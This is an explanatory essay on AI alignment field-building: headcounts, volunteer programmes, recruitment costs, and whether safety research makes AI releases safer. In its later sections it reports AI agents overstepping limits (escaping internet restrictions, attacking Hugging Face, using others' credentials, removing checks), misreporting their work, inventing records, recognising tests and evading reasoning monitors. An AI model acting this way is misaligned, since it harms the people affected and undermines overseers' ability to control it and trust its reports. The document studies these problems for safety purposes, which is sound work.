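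### Who works on aligning superintelligence?

Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett began a related dispute in June 2026 with *PSA*, their short post on how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They had met somebody who assumed that a large part of the safety community did, and wanted to correct the impression. Their list of people who do such work was brief:

- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing an idea of Paul Christiano's
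- probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind
- scattered people at universities or working alone

They counted evaluation, control, policy and most research on present models as indirect work. Unlike Wentworth, they didn't call this a mistake, and they pointed out that neither of them works on alignment. Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in 2023, when the field was about half its present size, so growth has evidently not satisfied the people who make this complaint.

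One researcher replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including those who study how to supervise models, how training generalises to new situations, what happens inside a model, and how models behave under pressure. Other readers named organisations missing from the post, such as MIRI and Softmax, and teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. But a few missing names can't account for most of the gap between Nguyen and Barnett's short list and several hundred people. Nguyen and Barnett's selection is also odd. They included some of the work on debate, although one reader objected that debate won't work at every level of capability and only produces rewards for training. They left out people who make commercial models more honest, who presumably learn a good deal about supervision that their employers never publish.

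Another reader thought the post had confused two goals. The first is to find a method that works however capable the AI becomes. The second is to find a method that works on the first superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors if they had enough time. The second goal is probably much easier and may be enough.

### Will today's methods work on stronger systems?

The researcher who counted a few hundred people expects many of them to work on the problems that decide the outcome. That would let developers align systems slightly more capable than people and then continue by "building the plane as we fly it". Developers might mostly need better measurements and a better scientific understanding. The researcher might suggest building model organisms (deliberately flawed models) as the best way to work on alignment, and a capable newcomer can do that.

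Sceptics answer that work on aligning today's models draws researchers towards methods that depend on those models being weak. For example, a company can catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That stops working if a later model reasons in a way people can't follow, or learns to write innocent-looking reasoning while planning something else. A hundred researchers could then spend years improving the method and still have nothing that works on the models that decide the outcome.

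Participants then discussed whether practice usually comes before theory. People canned food about fifty years before germ theory explained why it kept, and built steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. Einstein, however, started from a principle about gravity and acceleration in 1907 and had general relativity by 1915, with little help from new experiments. Either order is possible, but these examples are less useful for deciding which one suits alignment, because work on cans and engines could continue after mistakes. One participant noted that an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, and work on explosives carried on.

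If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody could learn from it in this way. One participant concluded that theory was the better choice, even though it would be very hard and probably wouldn't work. Another replied that people can delay superintelligence only for a limited time, so they will have to rely on what they learn from weaker systems. Each argument is mainly a reason to avoid the other approach, and neither shows that the favoured approach will succeed.

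Some evidence is encouraging. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, says that models trained on human writing come to understand human values "fairly innately". This makes it easier to tell a model what its developers want, a task theorists once expected to be a large part of the problem. But a model can understand what people value without acting on it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post, reports that more capable models are also more aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, but that the improvement is too small given the rising stakes.

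### What each answer means for recruitment

If present methods also work on more advanced AI, most of the few hundred people in the larger count are working on the right problem, and ordinary recruitment helps. At the leaving rates in the earlier example, 29 of every 100 recruits would become long-term researchers, which would enlarge a field of 300 by about 10%. It would hardly matter that most of them chose easy problems, because solving those would help solve the hard ones.

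If present methods don't carry over, only about 3 of the 29 are doing work that could decide the outcome. But if the existing field has the same mix, only about 30 of its 300 members are doing such work, so that group also grows by 10%. General recruitment still helps in this case if the 3 can make progress, but it is an expensive way to get them. A funder who could recognise three suitable people and support them for ten years would achieve as much as one who paid for a hundred. And if Wentworth is right that ordinary recruits can't make progress on these problems, general recruitment doesn't help at any scale.

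The two camps disagree less about what the next recruit should do. The researcher who defended incremental work accepts that it might fail during a period of very rapid AI progress, or never work particularly well. This researcher also thinks the field underrates foundational work and would welcome more investment in it. So on either view, someone who is good at theory and can tolerate years with little to show has good reason to try it. For others, incremental work is worthwhile if the optimists are right, and if not, they lose little except their time, unless the work also speeds up AI capabilities.

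### How to tell who is right

Developers change their methods with each model, so measurements showing that newer models are better aligned don't settle the question. The improvement could come from old methods that still work or from new ones that arrived just in time. To find out which, researchers could take the methods that existed when an older model came out and apply them, unchanged, to each later model. If the old methods still prevented bad behaviour after several large gains in capability, that would favour the optimists. If they failed after one or two, alignment researchers would have to keep inventing replacements, and AI progress could outpace them.

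The tests would have to be unrecognisable to the newer models. Researchers would also want to imitate the situation where people can't judge the answers. For example, they could ask non-experts to supervise a model that knows more about medicine than they do, then have doctors check whether the supervision worked.

A failure in these experiments would be more informative than a success. A method that fails on a model people can still contain is unlikely to work on one they can't, but a method that passes might still fail once a model can defeat its supervisors. Present safeguards are unreliable, since AI agents inside the leading companies have already tried to hack other organisations, but we can't tell from these incidents whether the methods used to work or never worked well.

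Theorists could produce evidence of their own. ARC intends its methods for large language models, so they could be useful before anyone builds a superintelligence. If a method that began as theory found a serious fault in a current model that the usual tests had missed, funders would have a visible result, and Alice would have a better chance of keeping her grant.

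## What can part-time and volunteer researchers contribute?

People who earn their living from another job can work on alignment in the evenings without a grant, and many do something like this. Some work alone and post their results on a forum. Others spend a few hours a week on a project under a mentor, try to finish a small study in a weekend, join a group that is open to anyone, or compete for a prize. Part-timers also repeat published experiments, write software for other researchers, and lead discussions in introductory courses.

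Part-time and volunteer research could affect how advanced AI turns out through its results, or by leading the people who do it into full-time research. Most programmes measure only their participants' careers, so there is much less evidence about the research.

### Research done in spare time

The volunteer group EleutherAI began in 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted an open alternative to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI would not release. Within a year, the group had published the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, and GPT-J, a model that anyone could download and examine. Few hobbyists in AI have made anything so widely used. But Google supplied the chips used to train GPT-J, and an open model helps people who want to make AI more powerful as well as those who want to make it safe.

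More recent volunteers have had more modest results. In August 2025 EleutherAI ran a research programme with no budget. More than 500 people applied, and 142 got places on 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 people were still active at the end. At least four papers got into conference workshops, which usually take shorter and less finished work than the main conferences. Only one of the four, about a low-compute way to stop language models making things up, has an obvious connection to safety. The others are about piano music, audio compression, and the trouble image-reading models have with spatial reasoning.

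Apart Research starts with weekend hackathons, in which teams have about 48 hours to produce a short report. By November 2025 it had held 45, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports. Most participants go no further. Apart invites the most promising to spend four to six weeks on a proposal, and then invites some of those to a fellowship of four to six months. Its 105 fellows have produced 22 peer-reviewed papers. One of these, which tested whether chatbots manipulate their users, was among the about 1.8% of submissions selected for a talk at a leading machine-learning conference. Apart also reports that Anthropic, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office have used its work. These figures come from an appeal for donations. They suggest that the hackathons mainly serve to find promising people, since the papers came after months of further support.

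The people Apart finds this way are often beginners. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an organiser's account of one hackathon site, reports that 25 of the 33 people who came submitted a report. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, 9 had done no more than some reading or a course on AI safety, and 2 had published on it.

In SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, mentees spend three months working remotely, for 5 to 20 hours a week, on a project that a more experienced researcher has proposed. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. According to its *Research program for AI risks*, most projects lead to papers or preprints. But anyone can post a preprint, so this is evidence that mentees finish their projects, not that the research is good.

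### What a prize contest bought

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then had two researchers, invited anyone to propose solutions to Alice's problem. Entrants had to find a training method that would reward an AI for telling the truth about the diamond in the vault. The danger was that the same method would also reward an AI for saying whatever people would believe from watching the camera. ARC looked for situations in which each proposed method would fail, and a proposal won a prize if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed.

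One group of entrants imagined a robber who steals the diamond and hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera to show a film of the diamond. He raises it in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until it goes up between two frames and no viewer could notice. What happens in the room barely changes from one attempt to the next, so truthful answers should barely change either. An AI that reports what people would believe answers "stolen" until the screen becomes too fast to see, then suddenly answers "safe". Developers could therefore penalise sudden changes in an AI's answers. ARC replied that the AI might store its knowledge as sentences, in which inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. Truthful answers could then change suddenly too.

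The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Its researchers were surprised by how many good entries there were, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches the researchers had already considered, and there was far more overlap than they expected.

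Two people working full-time had already thought of most of the ideas in nearly 200 proposals submitted to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). This is a hint that crowding can set in early when alignment research grows. The contest's design may have caused some of the overlap, because every entrant started from the same document and worked examples. To limit repetition, the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* allowed it to publish a counterexample to a common idea, which later entries then had to overcome.

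Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that ARC ran the contest mostly to find people to hire, rather than to get new ideas. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

Contests also take up judges' time. If reading and answering one proposal takes two hours, 197 proposals take about ten working weeks. An earlier competition, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds, according to LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish much of their work. The prize's organisers named their own lack of time and the prize's lack of prestige as obstacles.

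### Counting career changes

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project for a few weeks under a mentor. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates how many of them became researchers because of it. Arb looked up 101 people from three past camps and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project. Many of the 21 already had research experience in related subjects and might have published anyway. Excluding them left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

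Its survey gave a much wider range. Of the 24 people who replied, 4 (17%) called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed nobody's career among those who didn't reply, the rate falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb estimated the rate at 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. For a camp of 100 people costing $60,000 to $300,000 a year, its middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000 per new researcher. At 1.6%, each would cost $37,500 to $187,500.

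Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that the camp's organisers commissioned it and that Arb's directors had attended the camp. They did not try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work. They tentatively favour paying for new researchers over giving established ones more money, but concede that this does not help the field if money is what limits it.

*2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact's study of its own course, found a similar rate. BlueDot offered places to 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. Two years later 123 did, about 105 more. But 85 of the 105 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them enter it sooner. It credits the course with most of the other 20. Counting all 20, that would be about 6% of the people offered places and 16% of the 123 in the field, compared with the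 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's courses as a whole.

| Programme | Career changes | Rough cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | About 20 of 342 people probably wouldn't otherwise have joined the field | £7,500 |
| AI Safety Camp | 5 to 10 of every 100 | $12,000–$30,000 |
| Apart | 30 found posts, including some who might have done so anyway | $38,000 |

The costs in the top and bottom rows come from simple division. BlueDot spent about £440 on each student. Apart reports average costs of $12,500 for a hackathon, $1,000 for a place in its middle stage and $5,000 for a fellowship. The bottom row is calculated as if these averages held throughout Apart's history. Apart's money also paid for 22 papers, so the gap between the two American figures is smaller than it looks.

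None of these programmes compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part, which is normal in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes and found that none had published such a comparison, although funders had spent at least $70 million. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR and supports university groups, raised $50 million after identifying about 80 people who took full-time safety jobs following one of its programmes. It believes that a large fraction of them owe their careers mainly to Kairos, partly because many had attended no other organisation's events. But some may already have been heading into the field when they applied.

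A programme could check with little effort whether it changes people's careers by following up the last few applicants it accepts and the first few it rejects. The ranking near the cut-off is largely luck, so if the two groups' careers later differ, the programme is probably the reason. Organisers can reasonably object that they run programmes for the two or three best participants, and that no rejected applicant is comparable to them. But if a programme made no difference to people near the cut-off, its organisers would still need to show that it makes a difference to the best participants.

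### A salary from somewhere else

A hackathon place costs about $40, while Arb put a year's funding for a safety researcher at about $80,000. A funder can therefore afford to be wrong about most hackathon participants. Those who discover that they dislike research lose only a weekend, and nobody has had to hire or dismiss them.

Part-timers are free to choose problems that funders and employers would not. Bob kept his funding because he had small results to show, but someone who lives on a teacher's salary can work for years without results. Part-timers can also publish criticism that an AI company's employees might have to keep to themselves.

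Part-time research can also lead to full-time work in the field. Marius Hobbhahn began doing safety research on the side in 2022, during a doctorate in machine learning, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he recalls that the grant ended his worries about money and a stable career, and that the funder's confidence in him was encouraging. He paused the doctorate and joined the MATS fellowship in early 2023. He concluded that nobody was testing models for the deception he feared most, so he founded Apollo Research to do it.

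Hobbhahn was better prepared than a typical hobbyist. Someone gave him a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to prepare for this work. He says that Apollo would not exist without MATS, where he had time to develop his plans and found his first colleagues. His part-time research got him started, but the organisation grew out of a period when he could work on it full-time.

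People now seem to make this move faster. Kairos used to think that its most promising participants needed one to three years before they did useful work, and now estimates five to nine months. It says this is because people feel more urgency, and some leave university or a well-paid job to start. If Kairos is right, part-time programmes can still add researchers before the leading companies expect AI agents to build their own successors. But its estimate covers only about the top tenth of SPAR's mentees.

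### The cost of keeping up

If a researcher needs eight hours a week to stay current with new papers, new models and other people's projects, someone who works 40 hours has 32 left for research, and someone who works ten has two. Four of these part-timers count as one full-time equivalent (FTE), but together they do eight hours of research a week rather than 32.

| Hours worked per week | Research, if keeping up takes 8 hours | Research, if it takes 2 hours |
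|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 | 18 |
| 40 | 32 | 38 |

A volunteer working two hours a week would need sixteen years to do what a full-time researcher does in one. Volunteers are free to choose hard problems, but that freedom helps little if advanced AI arrives long before they finish.

The right-hand column is much more favorable to part-timers, and the task largely determines which column applies. Finding a neglected research direction requires knowing what everyone else is doing, while repeating one experiment requires understanding only one paper. Karnofsky recommended the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest to outsiders because alignment theory was so young that there was little past research to read. Entrants also had to make only a single move in a game, with examples to follow and permission to ask naive questions. He still expected most of them to spend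 more than half their time working out the rules. His own entries took 20 to 30 hours, and ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* says he would have won $15,000 if his seat on the board had not disqualified him.

Mentors can reduce the time newcomers spend keeping up with the field by telling them what to read and what to skip, but this takes time from the field's scarcest people. According to SPAR, its mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week. Suppose 130 mentors give five hours each, and 500 mentees work ten hours each. If each mentee spends eight of those hours keeping up, the mentees do 1,000 hours of research a week in total, using 650 hours of mentors' time. An experienced researcher's hour is probably worth more than one and a half of a beginner's, so the programme would reduce research output while it ran, and its benefit would have to come from the people it trained. If keeping up takes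 only two hours, the mentees do 4,000 hours of research for the same amount of mentoring, which looks much better.

Part-time researchers also have less access to models and computing power. They can send questions to a commercial model, but they can't examine its internals, watch it being trained, or test it before its developer releases it. Many can't pay for large experiments even on open models. BlueDot Impact has made 77 small grants totalling just over $50,000, mostly so that its students can buy computing time or access to models. Together, the grants would cover about six months of computing for one MATS fellow. A few hundred dollars is enough to test a published claim on a small model, but that test won't show whether the claim holds for the most capable models.

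Some volunteer projects are never finished. A volunteer who gets a new job or has a baby can stop at any time, and about 30% of the people in EleutherAI's programme had left by the end. An abandoned project usually leaves no report, so the next person can't find out that somebody tried the idea, or why it didn't work. Shorter projects lose fewer people, but few questions that affect how advanced AI turns out can be answered in a weekend.

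### Volunteers in astronomy and mathematics

In 2007 astronomers had pictures of nearly a million galaxies and far too few people to sort them by shape. They put the pictures on a website called Galaxy Zoo, and about 100,000 volunteers made more than 40 million classifications. Volunteers needed a few minutes' training, spent seconds on each picture, and could work independently. Because dozens of people looked at each galaxy, one person's mistakes hardly mattered. Volunteers could also notice things nobody had asked about, as when Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, spotted a strange glowing cloud of gas that is now named after her.

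The Polymath project tried something harder. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to work in the comments on his blog on a new proof of a difficult theorem, and about two dozen people found one in less than two months. A later project, on the gaps between prime numbers, lowered a proven limit from 70 million to 246 with the help of a method that James Maynard had found working alone. Anyone could join, but professional mathematicians did most of the work. They had already spent years keeping up with the field, so they could be useful in an evening. Participants also posted half-formed ideas for others to finish, whereas ARC's contestants worked separately and often had the same idea.

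Some alignment work resembles Galaxy Zoo. METR needs many tasks for testing AI systems, and Apart's participants wrote hundreds. Each task is self-contained, and METR can try it out before using it. Repairing research code is similar. BlueDot Impact's *SWE AI safety project guide* suggests that software engineers find published papers with buggy or incomplete code and get the experiments working again. An engineer can do this without having a view on how to align a superintelligence. If a well-known result doesn't replicate, full-time researchers may avoid spending months building on it.

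BlueDot has moved away from relying on occasional helpers to lead its discussion groups, although the job also seems well suited to volunteers. In 2022 it struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to anyone it knew. It now uses fewer people, who work half-time or more and lead five to ten courses each. It reports better discussions, which it attributes to training and regular practice.

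Proposing a new theory of alignment is more like Polymath. It suits a complexity theorist with a free evening a week, who already knows the mathematics and needs only a clear statement of the problem. A beginner with the same amount of time could need years just to do the reading.

### Hobbyists with AI assistants

Part-time researchers used to spend many of their few hours writing code, but AI systems can now write most of it. *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, published by BlueDot, recommends that people on a 30-hour project give all their coding to AI agents, since they don't have time to learn to code themselves. If coding would have taken 20 of the 30 hours and an agent reduces that to 5, the time left for everything else rises from 10 hours to 25.

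AI assistants might help part-timers even more by reading for them. If good summaries cut the time needed to keep up with the field from eight hours a week to four, someone who works ten hours a week could spend six hours on research instead of two, three times as much. Someone who works forty would go from 32 hours to 36, a gain of an eighth. Faster reading would therefore remove much of the full-timer's advantage, provided the summaries don't miss important papers. Nobody appears to have measured whether hobbyists with assistants produce more useful research, and full-timers can use assistants too, often with more computing power and better models.

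AI agents do best at routine, well-specified experiments, which used to be the natural work for a hobbyist. When any researcher can have an agent run such an experiment overnight, a volunteer adds less by running it. Volunteers can still choose questions worth asking and notice when an answer is wrong, but people usually learn to do both through the routine work. A beginner who has never debugged an experiment may not see that an agent's code tests the wrong thing, and then a mentor has to find the mistake.

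## Does more safety research make AI development safer?

Safety research makes AI safer only if the companies that build powerful AI use it. Companies adopt some safety methods and ignore others. They can also use a safety method to sell more capable products sooner, in which case extra research might increase the danger.

### Why companies adopt some methods and not others

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, considered what a company gains from safety research. A reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, and some research helps a company comply with regulations or makes its products more useful. A company has to weigh these benefits against the engineers' time and computing power the research uses, and against anything the model becomes less willing to do for customers.

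The clearest case of companies adopting safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Researchers developed it as a safety technique and published a key paper in 2017. It also made language models more helpful and less offensive to customers, and by 2023 it was standard in training at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies probably adopted it more for its usefulness than for its safety. Even so, about five years passed between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT. At that pace, a result published today would reach products in 2031, well after the leading companies expect AI agents to be building their own successors.

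Delaney and colleagues also counted what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024. Of 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 about interpretability. Only one was about model organisms, and none dealt specifically with risks from interactions between AI systems. The researchers expected companies to gain little further incentive to study these last two subjects, so progress might depend on governments, charities and universities. An outsider who works on them is unlikely to duplicate a company's research. But companies with little incentive to study a subject are also less likely to use what outsiders find.

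They found no papers on control either, though they didn't list it among the subjects with poor prospects. Two years later OpenAI was monitoring its own agents closely. In September 2026 an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes. The training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Published control research may have helped OpenAI, but a company whose agents keep getting round their restrictions has good reason to develop monitoring even without that research.

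Company policy can also require safety work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company significantly strengthened its protections because its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. But a company can rewrite its own policy, unlike a law. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Such an order would create work for independent testers whether or not their findings helped to sell anything.

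### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

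Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But a model that keeps trying is more likely to try things that nobody has allowed. For example, if a persistent agent is asked to update a database and doesn't have the password, it may look for somebody else's instead of stopping to say so, as a lazy agent would.

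This is unusually direct evidence that alignment tests can change what a company does, and the decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since Anthropic launched a rival model the same day. However, the tests may not have been the only reason. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was also facing the Florida lawsuit, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for that week. Business customers also don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model with a dangerous fault that its customers would never notice.

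OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after shelving GPT-6.1 and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), only days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own safety findings. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of noticing that it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

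Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so it is worrying to find some of it in GPT-6.2, the replacement. These results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra rather than with GPT-6.1, so it may still be a large improvement on the shelved model. But thezvi expects the problem to get harder and tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is falling behind.

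### Recruits who go into capabilities work

A training programme can't stop its graduates from using what they learn to make AI more powerful, but few seem to do so at first. In MATS's analysis of its alumni, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Someone at MATS has since put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs at 8 to 1, which is much less favourable. The figures may differ because they cover different cohorts or define the jobs differently, or because alumni move into capabilities work later in their careers.

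Defenders of these programmes answer that safety gains more from each recruit because the field is much smaller. One of them gave a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme sends 500 more to each. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the graduates went into capabilities.

But a better ratio may not lower the risk, because those 500 capabilities researchers also make the danger arrive sooner. Suppose that superhuman AI takes 50,000 person-years of capabilities research, which any number of researchers can divide among themselves. With 10,000 researchers it arrives in five years, and with 10,500 it arrives nearly three months sooner. Safety researchers would still do more work before it arrived, about 7,100 person-years instead of 5,000. But any safety work that takes four years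 and ten months, however many people help, would finish too late. Legislators would also have nearly three months less to prepare.

The number of safety recruits needed to make up for ten capabilities recruits depends on λ, the exponent that measures how much faster a field works when it gains people. The table still uses the invented 10:1 ratio and shows the worst case for the programme, in which capabilities research speeds up in direct proportion to its staff.

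| λ for safety research | Safety recruits needed to offset ten capabilities recruits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 (entirely serial) | No number is enough |

A programme that sends eight people into safety for each one it sends into capabilities passes this test easily. It would fail only if λ were below about 0.013, which would mean that doubling the number of safety researchers would speed up their work by less than 1%. Ordinary career changes are therefore a weak argument against recruitment, unless safety research is almost entirely serial or the people who leave are far more able than those who stay.

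One critic argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, loosely speaking, all grew out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if you count these companies, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far. The critic wasn't sure that the companies should count. The effects of three companies can outweigh those of hundreds of career changes, so we can learn little about this risk from a programme's average graduate. Others replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies must also credit them with getting people to think about catastrophic risks before powerful AI arrived. They thought that without those efforts, the same technology would have come slightly later, to a world that understood it less.

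Nobody can rerun the past twenty years to settle that. The argument is weaker for today's recruits, because so many other people and so much money now go into AI that one more safety graduate who moves to capabilities work barely changes how fast it advances.

### Better methods, earlier releases

Safety researchers can speed up AI development even if they never leave safety work. In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued this about research on keeping AI systems reliable in situations unlike their training. He expected companies to use that research mostly to release products sooner.

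Suppose a company will release a self-driving car once it causes fewer than one serious accident in ten million miles. If researchers halve the car's accident rate, it will meet that standard sooner. The company will then release it earlier, but it will be no safer at release than it would have been without their work.

One reader objected that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so a company that can easily make its car more reliable may choose to sell a slower and safer one. Critch disagreed. He thought reliability matters so much in real release decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right, so progress on reliability mostly changes the release date. He thought people learned a lot from working on the subject and wasn't telling them to avoid it, but he doubted that their results would directly do much for humanity's long-term survival.

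The two Astra releases fit his account fairly well. GPT-6.1 fell short of OpenAI's standard, and OpenAI then released a model that scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Whatever alignment work went into GPT-6.2 may have affected its release date more than its safety.

But Critch's argument applies much less to research that finds faults than to research that repairs them. If a company will release a model once it passes a set of tests, better repairs bring the release forward, while harder tests delay it. Researchers who want to slow releases down, or make them safer, therefore have a reason to prefer writing tests. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI built a new test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, and it was reporting results by 3 September. An alarming incident can evidently get a safety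 method into use in two months.

People had a similar argument about RLHF. ChatGPT depended on it, and ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in AI. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what a model does, and somebody had to get that working before anyone could try the harder versions. He was not persuaded that the research had done harm overall. But he rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and wanted alignment researchers to work on real alignment problems.

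A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought ChatGPT might plausibly account for $10 billion of investment. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make ChatGPT's share 2 to 5%. RLHF's share must be smaller, since ChatGPT's success came partly from a much stronger underlying model than earlier chatbots had. Another commenter thought RLHF would probably have been developed even without its early researchers, because John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done it or something equally good.

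If that is right, the early researchers did little harm and little good, because the investment and the safety benefits would both have come anyway. The more commercially useful a safety method is, the less one more researcher changes its benefits or harms.

### Scores that reassure too much

Safety research can also make people feel safer than they are. A company that publishes rising scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) may convince regulators and customers that the problem is under control. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether such scores measure safety. It compared dozens of models' results on a wide range of safety benchmarks with the models' general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them.

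"Safetywashing" (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with both a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. A correlation of 0.9, for example, means that one score predicts 81% of the variation in the other. A company could therefore raise its safety score by training a bigger model and present the result as a safety achievement. The paper calls this safetywashing, and proposes defining safety research as work on goals that researchers can empirically separate from general improvements in capability.

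A benchmark with a high correlation may still have value, since more knowledgeable models may really give fewer false answers, but its score would probably have risen without any safety researchers. Measures that don't improve automatically as models get larger are therefore better evidence of what the field has achieved. However, the proposed definition could exclude methods that make models both safer and more useful. RLHF did both, and so might some future method that matters more.

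The study covers models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-6.1, a newer model, shows the opposite pattern. OpenAI built it to do harder work with less supervision, but it did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its authority. Those tests evidently measure something other than general ability.

A good result on one safety test can still mislead people about a model's overall safety. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called its new model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". In the test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The two tests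 measured different behaviour, so both results can be correct. But a customer who read only the announcement would have thought the new model was safer in every way.

Models that recognise tests make this worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better when they think somebody is checking. Perhaps they had formed their own idea of what the test was for. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. So the test was useful for comparing models, but a poor guide to how often any of them would misbehave.

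OpenAI therefore also monitors its models at work and has other AI agents search for situations that make those models misbehave. These searches found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that got in their way. One model invented replacement records for lost data without telling the user. Extra researchers would do more good on this sort of work than by adding another benchmark that every new model passes, because benchmark scores don't reflect faults that nobody has thought to look for.

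### Influence outside research

If research has such mixed effects, training people in AI safety may be useful mainly for other reasons. The reader of Bergal's post who valued the field mainly for helping others understand the stakes also hoped for tools that help countries, companies or politicians reach agreements. The reader thought a few neglected technical projects were worth a good deal of investment too.

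Critch reached a similar position for different reasons. He thinks that AI systems which faithfully serve their own users could still make society less stable by giving everyone more power to pursue conflicting aims. In his view, alignment research helps partly by giving governments a way to think about the larger problem of keeping AI as a whole compatible with human survival. He praised the European Union's data protection law less for its details than for establishing that governments have a say in what technology companies build. But safety experts who go into policy can also do harm. One reader replied to Critch that the details matter a great deal, since established companies often capture their regulators and get rules that mainly burden new competitors.

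On this view, Alice, who gave up on her hard problem and moved to technical governance, may be one of the field's successes. The same reader of Bergal's post would judge a training programme by whether it sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others see the situation accurately. MATS's ratio of 8 to 1 doesn't show which, because a safety job at an AI company could be in either kind of place.

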